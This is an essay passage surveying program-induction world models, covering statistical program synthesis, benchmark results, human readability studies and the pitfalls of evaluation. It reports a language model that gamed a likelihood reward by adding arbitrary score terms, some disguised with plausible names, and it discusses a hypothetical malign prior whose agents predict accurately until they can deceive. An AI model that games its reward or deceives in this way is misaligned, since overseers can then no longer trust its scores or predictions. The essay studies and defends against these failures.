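In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write human common sense in formal logic by hand. Over about four decades, and at a cost of roughly $200 million, Cyc grew to tens of millions of facts and rules. It found some commercial uses, but it never reached the point Lenat had hoped for, where it contained enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. People wrote most of Cyc, so it isn't a test of program induction. But it shows how much a broad symbolic model has to contain,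 and that a model can have many millions of readable entries and still fall far short of generality.

But temporary models solve the problem of size by leaving general knowledge in a neural network. In the MSA, Llama's knowledge of shoulders, sleep and stomach viruses stays in its parameters, and only the few facts it retrieves for one story become code. People can check those facts, but the code doesn't show what Llama failed to retrieve, just as the fair-coin program didn't show that the search had missed alternation.

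Corrections to one program don't carry over to the next, either. Someone who thinks a pulled muscle should halve an athlete's strength can change 0.7 to 0.5 in Kay's program, but the same unchanged language model will write the next one. A correction to a lasting model would apply everywhere. Without one, two programs written on the same day might give the same injury different effects, and nothing in the system would reconcile them.

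Wong and colleagues suggest that future versions could save useful concepts in a growing library, as DreamCoder does. Corrections would then last, but a library that became general enough would bring back the problem of size. Without such a library, the readable part is closer to a worked argument about a single case than to a world model in the usual sense. For many decisions, a good argument about the case is what people need, but Ruthenis is looking for a body of knowledge that people can study.

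### Programs for real data

Program induction has been tested on real measurements mainly in statistics. A statistician modeling data chooses a likelihood and priors, fits the model, checks it and tries again, and each of these models can be a probabilistic program. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025) reviews attempts to automate this work. Older attempts required experts to design a language for one type of data and a way to search it. Saad and colleagues' 2019 method, for example, used Bayesian inference to choose programs from languages defined by probabilistic grammars. BoxLM, a 2024 system by Li, Fox and Goodman, instead used one copy of GPT-4 to propose a program and another to help refine it.

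RefineStat tries to do the same with a single small language model of at most 8 billion parameters. Only about one in ten of the programs that such models wrote unaided ran and produced usable samples. Forcing the models to follow the programming language's grammar raised the share to 21%. RefineStat raised it to between 45% and 50% by also checking the meaning of each statement, for example by rejecting a negative variance or an argument that a distribution doesn't accept.

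RefineStat then fits the program to the data and runs seven checks, most of which test whether the fitting worked properly. If too few succeed, the language model rewrites the likelihood, and if that doesn't help, it rewrites the prior. From the programs that pass, RefineStat picks the one with the best predictive score. To compute this score, it estimates how much probability the model would give each data point after learning from all the others, takes the logarithms and adds them up. Higher is better:

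| Data | Expert's program | RefineStat | BoxLM | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of coaching at eight schools | −30.70 | −30.68 | −30.42 | −30.74 |
| Ages and lengths of 27 dugongs | 22.43 | 8.35 | 23.40 | 22.83 |
| Peregrine falcons in the French Jura, 1964–2003 | −112.60 | −114.29 | −173.11 | −133.29 |
| Failure rates of heart surgery on infants | −39.73 | −46.51 | −38.03 | −38.73 |
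| Simulated counts | −26.53 | −23.39 | not tested | −34.95 |

Every automatic method came close to the expert on some datasets and fell well short on at least one other. On the falcons, RefineStat was within two points of the expert, while BoxLM was 60 points behind. Kanda and colleagues call RefineStat's result on the dugongs "slightly lower", which understates the gap. RefineStat trailed by 14 points over 27 animals, so the expert's program assigned about 1.7 times as much probability density to a typical dugong's true length.

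These datasets may also have been in the language models' training data, since they come from a public collection of statistical examples. Kanda and colleagues changed the wording of the data and instructions and got similar results from one of their language models, but they accept that this is limited evidence against memorization.

These systems can model data on subjects as different as falcons and heart surgery without a new language for each, which BPL and DreamCoder could not have done. But people had already decided what to measure and put the results in labeled columns, so the systems did not have to solve perception and encountered few unforeseen variables. The resulting programs are also narrow, and one covers only how a dugong's length relates to its age. As in the MSA, the generality is in the language model that writes the programs.

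### Building a world from a stated goal

A harder test is to write one program in which many parts have to work together. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang et al., 2026) tests whether AI models can build machines in Blender, a 3D graphics program. In the simplest task, the model sees a still picture of a mechanism and has to make it move correctly. The next task involves chains of 4 to 13 steps, in which a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over some dominoes and tip a seesaw. In the last two tasks, the model gets no picture, only a list of parts or a goal, and has to work out the rest.

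Claude Opus 5.5 scored the results from 0 to 10 on motion or cause and effect. The first two rows below show coding agents. The other models wrote their programs in one attempt, and GPT-6 Astra then repaired technical errors without changing the design.

| | One mechanism, from a picture | Chain, from a picture | Chain, from a parts list | Machine, from a goal | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
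| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 6.32 | 5.25 | 6.11 | 5.82 | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 5.68 | 4.08 | 5.70 | 5.17 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 5.08 | 2.47 | 3.34 | 2.55 | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 3.24 | 1.84 | 2.75 | 1.85 | 31% |
| Kimi K3 alone | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 18% |

A program can run without modeling its world correctly. After repairs, 95% of Kimi K3's programs for the parts-list task ran, but their average score for cause and effect was 0.40. The best agent met 90% of the goal conditions, but its mechanisms scored only 5.82, so its worlds often reached the right final state without a fully convincing chain of causes. A person who used such a world to predict what would happen if one domino were missing could easily get the wrong answer.

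Scores also fell as the chains got longer. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Astra on its own each scored about a fifth as much on 13-step chains as on short ones. Astra in Codex had the smallest drop, which suggests that better agents can delay the decline. Schwoebel and colleagues found the same pattern with written rules, but the models here were far stronger and the programs longer.

Astra's lead may be somewhat inflated because it wrote the goal descriptions and, in Codex, assembled the reference animations for the chains. The judge used sampled frames to decide whether a world met its goal, so a scripted animation could pass if it looked right. The tasks are also less open than "build a world from a goal" suggests, because Peng and colleagues specified the required objects, the physical rules, and the initial and final states for each goal, leaving the models to design a machine.

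When Peng and colleagues added frames from a video of the mechanism in motion, most models improved only modestly, and Astra alone did not improve. This may be the most worrying result for program induction, because learning a world model depends on turning observations into better code.

### Leaving appearance to a neural network

Much of the detail in an open world is visual, and writing code for all of it would be impractical. The system in *Code World Model* therefore keeps only the state of the world in code and uses a video model to generate its appearance. In the paper's main example, a player assassinates the ruler of a fantasy city and leaves. The struggle for succession, the disruption of trade and the shifts in loyalty should continue out of sight. A video model trained on what appears on screen would have little chance to learn such social consequences.

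In the proposed design, a coding agent makes the rare, difficult decisions, such as declaring a state of emergency and writing new rules for patrols. Ordinary code handles the frequent, simple updates, such as where each guard is standing and whether a blow lands. Software then draws an animation of simple shapes that shows where everything is and how the camera moves, and a video model turns this animation and a written description into detailed footage. Training the video model for this task used only about 5.6 hours of recorded gameplay.

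The division makes the important part of the world readable, so anyone can check the code to see who rules the city. But the code's next state depends only on its current state and the actions taken, so if the video model adds an open window to a wall, nobody can climb through it unless the agent records the window in the code.

So far, the system is mostly a proposal, and nobody has yet run the city example. The results are sample videos, without measurements, of simple worlds that GPT-5.6 Sol built on top of existing game code. The video model doesn't run in real time. *Code World Model* also concedes that coding agents still struggle to write complex game mechanisms from scratch.

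An invented city also makes the social problem easier. Any plausible aftermath of the assassination is acceptable, because the coding agent has no facts to get wrong. A model of a real city would have to predict what its inhabitants actually did.

The system also generates pictures from code, the reverse of what a learner in the real world has to do. *Code World Model* includes one small step toward inferring code from pictures, using recordings of real streets. The researchers could make matching animations of simple shapes because the dataset already included a 3D reconstruction of each street and labels for its objects.

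## Whether learned programs stay readable as they grow

A model that covers more of the world usually needs more code, and researchers tend to judge its readability themselves. Ellis and colleagues write that DreamCoder's sorting program "reads naturally" when it uses the learned library. *LILO*, however, describes DreamCoder's libraries as hard to decipher unless the reader knows the subject and is familiar with lambda calculus, a mathematical notation for functions. The best way to settle such disagreements is to give people the programs and test what they understand.

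The most direct tests come from inductive logic programming, a branch of program induction in which a system learns logical rules from examples. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) borrowed from school reading tests to define a program's comprehensibility as the share of new cases that people classify correctly after studying the program briefly. The title refers to a standard set by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1988, which requires a learning system to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the examples alone.

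### Rules about families and a made-up chemistry

In one experiment, 43 cognitive science students had to learn a concept called "exothermic" in a made-up chemistry. It had the same structure as "grandparent", but unfamiliar names hid the resemblance. One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions. After they saw the four rules that the learning system had found, their average rose to 5.24. Students who saw the rules without this first attempt averaged 4.33, so practice can't explain most of the improvement. The students could use a learned program that they could rarely work out themselves. But they all knew Prolog, the logic programming language the rules were written in, and four rules is a very small program.

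The other experiment tested what makes such programs easy to understand. In it, 78 students read four programs about family relationships, all named `p`. Some versions used an extra definition, `p1`, which means "parent". This is the version for grandparent:

```
p(X, Y)  if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y)
p1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
p1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)
```

The extra definition is library learning in miniature. Without it, the program for great-grandparent needs eight rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers over three generations. With it, three are enough. Students answered seven questions about each program and tried to give it a meaningful name:

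| Relation | Rules without `p1` | Rules with `p1` | Students who named it correctly (of 78) | Their average score | Average score of students who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who could name a program understood it better, but this may only mean that good readers do well at both tasks. Asking students to name the program before answering the questions didn't help them. But Muggleton and colleagues report that students understood programs that used the words `father` and `mother` better than programs with meaningless names, as we would expect from Wentworth's argument about labels.

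The extra definition made little difference. It seemed to help only with great-grandparent, and only when the other names were meaningless and students answered the questions before naming the program. Even then, the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Length was also a poor guide to difficulty. The 78 students averaged about 6.2 on great-grandparent, which has the longest program without `p1`, and 4.2 on ancestor. The ancestor program is short but recursive. It refers to itself by defining an ancestor as a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. Everyone read it last, so tiredness may explain part of the low score.

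### An explanation that made players worse

Learned rules can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The game has the same structure as tic-tac-toe, but the researchers had found no consistent effect with ordinary tic-tac-toe, partly because many adults already played it well.

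Their system learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. A "pair" means two of a player's marks on a line whose third place is empty. In English, the rules are:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent's reply you have no pairs but can use the two-move rule.

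Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people online and analyzed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average. Everyone practiced on nine positions and saw the correct moves. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, adapted from the learned rules. On later test positions, the explanations improved play where a win was two moves away (p = 0.028), worsened it where a win was three moves away (p = 0.005), and made no clear difference where a win was one move away.

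The three-move rule has five clauses of its own and uses two more from the two-move rule. When players described their strategies, the online group rarely covered more than two clauses, and a small group of students rarely covered more than four. Ai and colleagues propose that a learned program helps people only within a "cognitive window", meaning that it is small enough to absorb and that applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem directly.

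To estimate what people can absorb, they treat a reader as someone searching through possible programs, much as a machine would. In this game, each clause follows one of four templates and has up to three slots, with two basic operations to choose from for each slot:

number of programs with n clauses = (4 × 2³)ⁿ = 32ⁿ

There are 1,024 possible two-clause programs, about a million with four clauses, and about 34 billion with seven. A reader who understands only part of a seven-clause rule may end up with a wrong strategy, which could be worse than having no rule.

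The one-move rule didn't help because it saved players no effort, since they would look for a winning move anyway. The two-move rule lets players count pairs instead of searching through the opponent's replies. A good definition can therefore help readers considerably if it saves them from working something out.

The explanation for the harm is less certain than the harm itself. Ai and colleagues took the limits of two and four clauses from players in the same study, and describing a rule is harder than following it. Three-move positions also require more looking ahead, whatever the length of the rule. People can also play better because of a rule without being able to say what it is, which is a warning for anyone who hopes that they will correct learned programs. Even for the two-move rule, only 2 of 37 descriptions from online players who had seen the explanations met the researchers' standard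 for a good description.

Teaching a complicated program in stages may help people understand it. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood some concepts better if they learned a simpler one first. A library of functions has a natural teaching order, because later functions use earlier ones.

### When a language model writes the explanation

The researchers in the Island Game had to adapt the rules by hand, which would be impractical for a large program. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. The system learned to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. Language models then explained the learned program in plain English.

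The researchers analyzed results from 144 people. Of these, 40 studied examples with feedback, 62 also received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these problems.

A further analysis covered the 56 people who did best on their first problem. On the circuits, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those with no explanation, while the language models' explanations didn't help. The researchers didn't plan this comparison, so it needs repeating. They suggest that the experts' explanations worked better because they were brief and focused on the main rule.

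The study also tested language models as reviewers. Three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the automatic explanations above the handwritten templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. For one task, other highly rated explanations made the critical error of ignoring how the circuit was connected, which human experts caught before the trial. The models had instructions to reward depth and detail, which may be why they preferred longer explanations, and today's models are much more capable. Even so, an AI reviewer's approval is poor evidence that people will learn from an explanation.

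### Programs that control machines

Learned programs can also control a robot or a factory schedule, and their readers have to understand the machine as well as the code. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that this is why researchers in the field so rarely test these programs on human readers, and it proposes a score based on language models instead. It also distinguishes the problem from measuring the readability of ordinary software, because a system that learns to control a machine is trained to earn high rewards and doesn't necessarily produce readable code. The score may be useful for comparing programs, but the circuit study shows why researchers should check it against human readers.

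The existing tests are encouraging but small. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (2021), people with a basic knowledge of programming read flawed control programs and edited them to improve the programs' performance. This is good evidence that the programs were usable, although people can sometimes improve a program by trial and error without understanding it. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) used a questionnaire about logical rules that described a robot's decisions. Participants did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the paper describes the experiment as minimal and recommends more rigorous ones.

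Other researchers measure properties of the program instead of testing how well people can read it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses running time and memory as substitutes for how easily a person could work through the program, because studies with people are expensive. Ringer and Tokio (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, argue that a program has to be compact enough to read and simulate, not just written out explicitly. They simplify programs one edit at a time and keep an edit only if it preserves performance, but they also rely on substitute measures.

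*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) shows how much these measures can miss. It calls its factory-scheduling programs more interpretable than neural networks and leaves tests with people to future work. One of its rules, slightly rearranged, is:

```
if 1 + 1.20*AO + 0.79*LD > 1.84*ST + 0.84*(AM + JD):
    use MWR
```

`MWR` prioritizes the jobs with the most work remaining, `AO` reflects how many operations are available, and `ST` reflects how much their durations vary. Anyone can calculate what the rule will do in a given case, which is much harder with a neural network. It is less obvious why `ST` should have a weight of 1.84, or whether 1.4 would be a mistake.

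### What a library costs its readers

DreamCoder's sorting program is short because of its learned library, but one of its five calls uses a function four layers deep. The description-length score counts each definition only once, which reflects the effort of a reader who remembers every definition but understates it for a newcomer who has to look each one up.

New definitions can slow readers down. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) varied the length of rule sets and how new concepts were introduced. Longer sets took more time to read, as expected. Giving a new concept its own definition also consistently took readers longer than leaving it implicit. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), which describes a similar experiment, had predicted the opposite. Length and new definitions affected accuracy much less than reading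 time, so people seem to have coped with harder rules by taking longer.

One of LILO's functions shows what a reader has to do. Its string-editing library contains `replace_consonant_with_substring`, which takes two pieces of text, s and t, and a word. Here it is in simplified notation, with the three learned definitions it depends on:

```
replace_consonant_with_substring(s, t, word) =
    replace_if_match_substring(word,
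        replace_first_occurrence(word, t, s),
        not vowel_regex)

replace_if_match_substring(word, new, pattern) =
    new, if the first letter of word matches pattern
    word, otherwise

replace_first_occurrence(word, t, s) =
    s + t + everything in word after its first letter

vowel_regex = 'a' or 'e' or 'i' or 'o' or 'u'
```

Substituting the definitions gives:

```
if the first letter of word is not a, e, i, o or u:
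    s + t + everything in word after its first letter
otherwise:
    word
```

With s = "g" and t = "d", the function turns "table" into "gdable" and leaves "apple" unchanged. A single call replaces 14 calls in the starting language, but checking that call requires reading four definitions, and the unfolded version is easier to follow.

The library helps people more as they read more programs that use it. DreamCoder learned roughly 20 list operations while working on 109 tasks, and someone who studied all the solutions could learn each operation once and recognize it afterwards. An auditor investigating one surprising prediction benefits less, because most of the definitions will be new to them.

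### Names that helped and names that misled

Part of the difficulty with LILO's function comes from its names, which a language model wrote. Stitch gives the functions it extracts only numbers, such as `fn_51`. LILO then shows a language model each function's code and some examples of its use, and asks for a name and a description. This allows a direct test of whether labels help a reader, although the reader in this case is another language model, Codex. The table shows the average share of test tasks that Codex solved without help from an ordinary program search:

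| | String editing | Scene questions | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Library with numbered functions | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Library with names and descriptions | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |

The numbered functions made Codex worse at all three kinds of task. In string editing, the average fell by 23 points. (*LILO* gives a drop of 30.6, the difference between the best runs.) Adding names and descriptions recovered about 10 of those points and most of the small loss on scene questions, but nothing in drawing. Even with names, Codex did no better than it had without a library. The exact figures are uncertain because each version had only three runs and the results varied widely between them. Still, the string-editing result suggests that code can be correct and compact but hard for a language model to use until someone labels it.

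*LILO* acknowledges that some of the labels were wrong and suggests that this is why they didn't help with drawing. For example, `double_length_loop_move_rotate` draws a polygon whose sides are twice the standard length. According to its description, the length doubles at every step, but a shape drawn that way would never close. *LILO* notes that the language model, which wrote the descriptions in sequence, sometimes repeated a statement that was true of one function but not of another.

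The published library contains more errors. `replace_first_occurrence` always replaces the first letter, so `replace_first_occurrence("table", "d", "g")` returns "gdable". Someone who trusted the name would expect it to leave "table" unchanged, because the word has no "d" to replace. In the scene library, `filter_objects_by_material` selects only metal objects, while the similarly named `filter_by_material` lets the user choose the material.

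According to its description, another function, `count_remaining_objects_by_color_and_shape`, removes objects of a given color and shape, then counts what remains. In a scene with a red cube, a blue cube and a green ball, removing the red cube leaves two objects, but the function returns 1 because it counts only the remaining cubes. It correctly answers the questions in its examples, such as how many cubes would be left without the red ones, so those examples wouldn't expose the mistake.

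These cases support the worry that plausible names can mislead, but they also show that names in code can be checked. Anyone can find out what `replace_first_occurrence` does by reading its one-line definition or trying it on a word. A wrong name for a hidden variable in a world model would be harder to catch.

### From a few rules to thousands of lines

The longest program that Muggleton and colleagues gave their students had eight rules, and the rule that harmed players of the Island Game had seven clauses. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. The experiments don't show how well people would understand a learned world model of that size, and there are reasons to think their results could overestimate or underestimate it.

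A person could read 4,000 lines in about 11 hours, at ten seconds a line. Understanding how the lines work together is harder, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of lines. A model with 4,000 rules has about eight million pairs, and in PoE-World many rules can affect the same prediction. If people struggle to absorb seven connected clauses, they won't be able to keep a whole model of this kind in mind.

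A professional programmer wouldn't try to read the whole program. To find out why the player stopped on a ladder, they could search for the rules about ladders and run only those on the relevant frames. Participants in the logic-program experiments had little time and no such tools, so their scores may be a poor guide to what an expert could do, especially when a model's parts are mostly independent.

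Even a reader who understands a model may fail to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they had and whether people could see how they worked. People were better at anticipating the predictions of a transparent model with few inputs. But transparency didn't make them more likely to follow the model when that would have helped, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because it gave them too much information.

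A good test of a large learned world model would therefore include errors for people to find. Researchers could change a few rules in a model like PoE-World's, then measure how many of the errors programmers find and how long they take. One group could have the readable code, a second the same code with the names removed, and a third only the model's predictions and a replay check. If the first group found no more errors than the third, the code would have added little to testing alone.

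## How a program can score well and still be a bad model

People who can't read a whole program have to judge it by its results, such as how probable it makes the data and whether it reproduces recorded events. A search uses the same results to choose between programs. Both measures can be misleading, and a program's score can rise without its predictions improving.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 1

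A fair-coin program gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. Suppose a programmer adds two copies of this distribution together and uses the sum to score each toss. Heads and tails now each get a value of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so the total over all outcomes is 2 instead of 1. The program still gives heads and tails equal weight, but its log score rises by one bit (about 0.69 nats) per toss.

An error of one bit per toss is enough to invalidate a comparison of description lengths. In the earlier coin example, the fair coin took 5 bits plus 1 for each toss, and strict alternation took 12 bits in total. With the doubled distribution, the tosses take no bits. Even if the doubling adds 3 bits of code, the total is 8, so the doubled coin scores better than strict alternation on a perfectly alternating sequence. No real code could achieve this, because a zero-bit message can't distinguish heads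 from tails.

Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, define this kind of failure using a program's marginal likelihood, Z(y). This is the probability that the program assigns to a dataset y after averaging over its hidden variables. A program is guilty of likelihood hacking if

Σ Z(y) ≠ 1

where the sum runs over every possible dataset (for continuous data, it becomes an integral). A total below 1 also counts, although it doesn't usually help the score.

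### What a language model found when the score was its reward

Karwowski and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 4 billion parameters to write programs in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic models. Each program had to model three tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and the reward was the log of the program's marginal likelihood. Three tosses have only eight possible results, so the researchers could check a program by adding up its probabilities for all eight.

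An ordinary program draws the coin's bias uniformly from 0 to 1. It gives three heads and three tails a probability of 1/4 each and the other six results 1/12 each, which adds up to 1. Its reward is the natural log of the result's probability, either −1.39 or −2.48 nats. No valid program can score above 0, because no probability exceeds 1. But in both training runs, some programs scored between 7 and 20, and 20 was the highest reward the researchers allowed.

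Every program that scored above 3 used a PyMC feature that adds an arbitrary term to the log score. One program added a constant 9.21 nats, which multiplied all its probabilities by about 10,000. Adding a constant doesn't change a program's inferences, but adding other terms distorts them. Another program added 10 nats when the coin's bias was near one half and subtracted 1,000 otherwise, so it would infer that the coin was fair whatever the tosses showed.

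Another program used the tosses to set the coin's bias, then scored itself on the same tosses. In the extreme case, this gives each of the eight possible results a probability of 1, for a score of 0. A valid program could also score 0, so the problem is visible only in the sum of the probabilities, which is 8 instead of 1.

Some of the added terms had names such as "smoothness" or `bias_prior`, which suggest normal statistical practice, so a reader who trusted the names would have missed the exploit. The language model may have been imitating ordinary code, since statisticians use the same PyMC feature for legitimate purposes.

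The exploits appeared within the first few training steps, which is not very surprising, because the prompt listed the feature among the permitted tools and the language model wrote about 800 programs per step. When Karwowski and colleagues tested seven untrained language models, 0.79% of the programs these models wrote contained an exploit, which would be about six in every 800. Training probably made exploits more common, since about 4% of the working programs used the feature, though only 106 of about 34,600 working programs scored above zero. These short runs don't show that training would eventually make exploits the norm, but a search that keeps only its highest-scoring program can return an exploit after finding just one.

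Testing on new data, the usual protection against overfitting, doesn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote regression programs in Stan, a language for statistical models, and was rewarded for how they scored on data they had not been fitted to. One program added its squared errors to its score, so worse predictions earned a higher reward. It scored 1,842, compared with an average of about −3. Training never converged on such programs, though, and at least one prompt had included an example that scored the same data twice.

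### A language that rules out the exploit

Karwowski and colleagues' solution is a restricted language with three rules:

- A program must score each data point exactly once and can't use it for anything else beforehand.
- It can't add arbitrary terms to the score.
- It can't add distributions together, although it can mix them using weights that add up to 1.

A 50–50 mixture of two identical fair coins gives heads a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the total remains 1. The researchers prove that the same is true of every program in the language. With two tosses, for example, the score is the probability q of the first toss multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Summing over all the results gives

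Σ q(first) × [Σ q(second | first)] = Σ q(first) × 1 = 1

The sum in brackets is 1 whatever the first toss was, because the rules allow only proper distributions. The full proof extends this reasoning to hidden variables, branches and any number of data points.

The researchers also built checkers for existing languages. Their PyMC checker rejected all 20 known exploits in a test set and accepted an ordinary coin model. The test was easy because banning one feature was enough to catch all 20, and a single ordinary program is too few to estimate how often the checker raises false alarms. In a check of 37,339 programs, it rejected all 116 that had positive scores. But Python programs can alter their own models while running, so no such checker can catch everything.

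Stan allows stronger guarantees because it restricts what its programs can do. Karwowski and colleagues used a simplified version of their Stan checker in some training runs and a language model as a judge in others. An audit found no incorrect totals in 638 programs from three runs with one of these safeguards, and 11 in 961 programs from six runs without them. At that rate, the protected runs would have had about seven incorrect totals, so the safeguards probably helped.

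The restrictions also exclude some legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from the web, 62% worked in the restricted version with minor changes or none, and the researchers estimate that two further fixes would raise this to 79.5%. The models still excluded include hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and must be inferred from observations. World models often need this structure, so the restrictions may exclude a larger share of them than of Stan models overall, unless the language's designers add it as a trusted building block.

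PoE-World avoids the problem in another way. Separate software calculates the probabilities, so the generated code can't inflate its own score like this.

### Valid probabilities from a false model

Once the totals are correct, the score has a clear meaning. Karwowski and colleagues show that

average log score on new data = constant − KL(true distribution ‖ program's distribution)

The KL divergence measures how far the program's distribution is from the true one, and it is zero only when they match. Raising the average score therefore brings the program's predictions closer to the true distribution.

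But the proof guarantees only the total. A fair-coin program has valid probabilities and is still wrong about a coin that alternates.

A program can match the data perfectly and still be wrong about causes. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the sidewalk is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. One program samples whether it rains, then whether the sidewalk is wet. Another first samples whether the sidewalk is wet, with a probability of 34%, then makes rain 79% likely if it is wet and 5% likely if it isn't. Apart from rounding, both programs give every combination of rain and wetness the same probability, so passive observation can't separate them. They are also about the same length, so a preference for shorter programs gives little reason to pick either. But if someone hoses down the sidewalk, the first program correctly leaves the chance of rain at 30%, while the second raises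 it to 79%.

### Why replay checks miss mistakes

Scores from replay checks, like the ones Rodionov's agents ran on their game models, are harder to inflate because each prediction either matches the record or doesn't. The checks can also catch the mistake about rain if the record includes days when someone used a hose. But they test only the situations in the record. For example, an environment with 20 on-off switches has more than a million possible states, and a recording of 1,000 steps can cover at most 0.1% of them.

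A perfect replay score provides some evidence about new situations. If a model passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n, so 1,000 passes suggest an error rate below 0.3%. This calculation overstates the evidence from a recording, because consecutive steps are usually similar. It also applies only if new situations arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

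Planning breaks that condition because a planner chooses the actions with the best predicted results, which favors plans the model overrates. If a model greatly overrates 1% of plans, a planner that compares 1,000 plans will find about ten of these and probably choose one. For example, WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly, so a planner could choose a route through the air that the real game doesn't allow. Recording what happens when the plan fails and then repairing the model works well in a game, but less well where the first failure is expensive or irreversible.

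A replay check also can't rule out a program that follows the true rule for the first 1,000 steps and a different one afterwards. The usual defense is to prefer short programs. If the code for the switch takes 20 bits, the program starts out about a million times less probable than the same program without it. This defense works as long as the switch has to be written into the code.

### Could the shortest program contain something that reasons?

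In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how the switch might add nothing to a program's length. His argument concerns the universal prior, which Solomonoff induction uses to weight every possible program by its length. Xu restates the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

The universal prior penalizes length but not running time, so a short program that simulates a universe counts as simple. Xu guesses that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading off predictions might take only 16 bytes. If such a universe ran for long enough, intelligent beings with goals might evolve in it. They might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions, and that some of the prior's predictions are read from part of their own universe. They could then predict accurately until they had gained influence, and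 give a false prediction when it served their goals. The beings would choose when to switch, so the program would need no extra code to specify the timing.

The correct explanation of the data might not be much shorter, because a program that simulates our universe also has to specify which camera or keyboard produced the data. The beings could concentrate on people whose version of the prior favored them. Xu guesses that such people would exist in between one in a million and one in a billion universes. The beings could also focus on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together, these choices would give them an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits, but the figures are speculative.

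*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings could not do the necessary calculations. No program can compute the universal prior, so they could not simulate anyone who used it. They could simulate people who used a practical approximation, but such an approximation would favor fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is extremely slow. One commenter replied that influence doesn't require an exact simulation. An expert competing to advise a government can guess how officials will judge the candidates without simulating the government. The reply is fair, but rough guesses may not be accurate enough to manipulate predictions in another universe.

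In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than before. Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts, so its hypotheses must explain why its data come from one particular sensor. A hypothesis in which beings simulate only important decision-makers would explain this. But those beings would need a simple universe, a great deal of computing power and a strong interest in influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice".

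Another defense relies on the guarantee that Solomonoff induction can fall only a fixed number of bits behind any predictor it includes. A commenter on Wyeth's post noted that a similar guarantee holds for a computable version limited to short, fast programs. A second commenter replied that a program with goals could wait for the right moment to make a false prediction. The guarantee limits the total loss but not when it occurs. For example, a 12-bit loss could come from a single event to which the system gave 1/4,096 of the probability that the included predictor gave it. The second commenter added that the program could also make false predictions about actions that nobody was likely to take, errors that replay checks could also miss.

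The argument doesn't closely match present systems. Neither DreamCoder's short programs nor PoE-World's rules could simulate a universe, and a search that had to simulate one before getting its first prediction would run out of time. Results about ideal Solomonoff prediction also may not apply to practical versions. Two standard defenses of the theory are that different universal priors converge with enough data and that computers can approximate them. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points to a conflict between these defenses, because the approximations don't always converge.

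Matolcsi argues that the problem doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction (*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, 2024). A reviewer of Xu's post likewise expects it to affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations of its own observations, because such an AI might conclude that it was in a simulation and try to please whoever was running it. This would require far more reasoning about other universes than fitting rules to a game does.

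A less exotic possibility is that the search finds a program that is itself a learning system. One commenter on Wyeth's post thought a brute-force search over programs might do this. The program could fit every recorded observation and then change its predictions as new data arrived. Its code might be short and easy to read, but a reader would still have to work out what it would learn next.

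## Whether readable world models would improve oversight of AI

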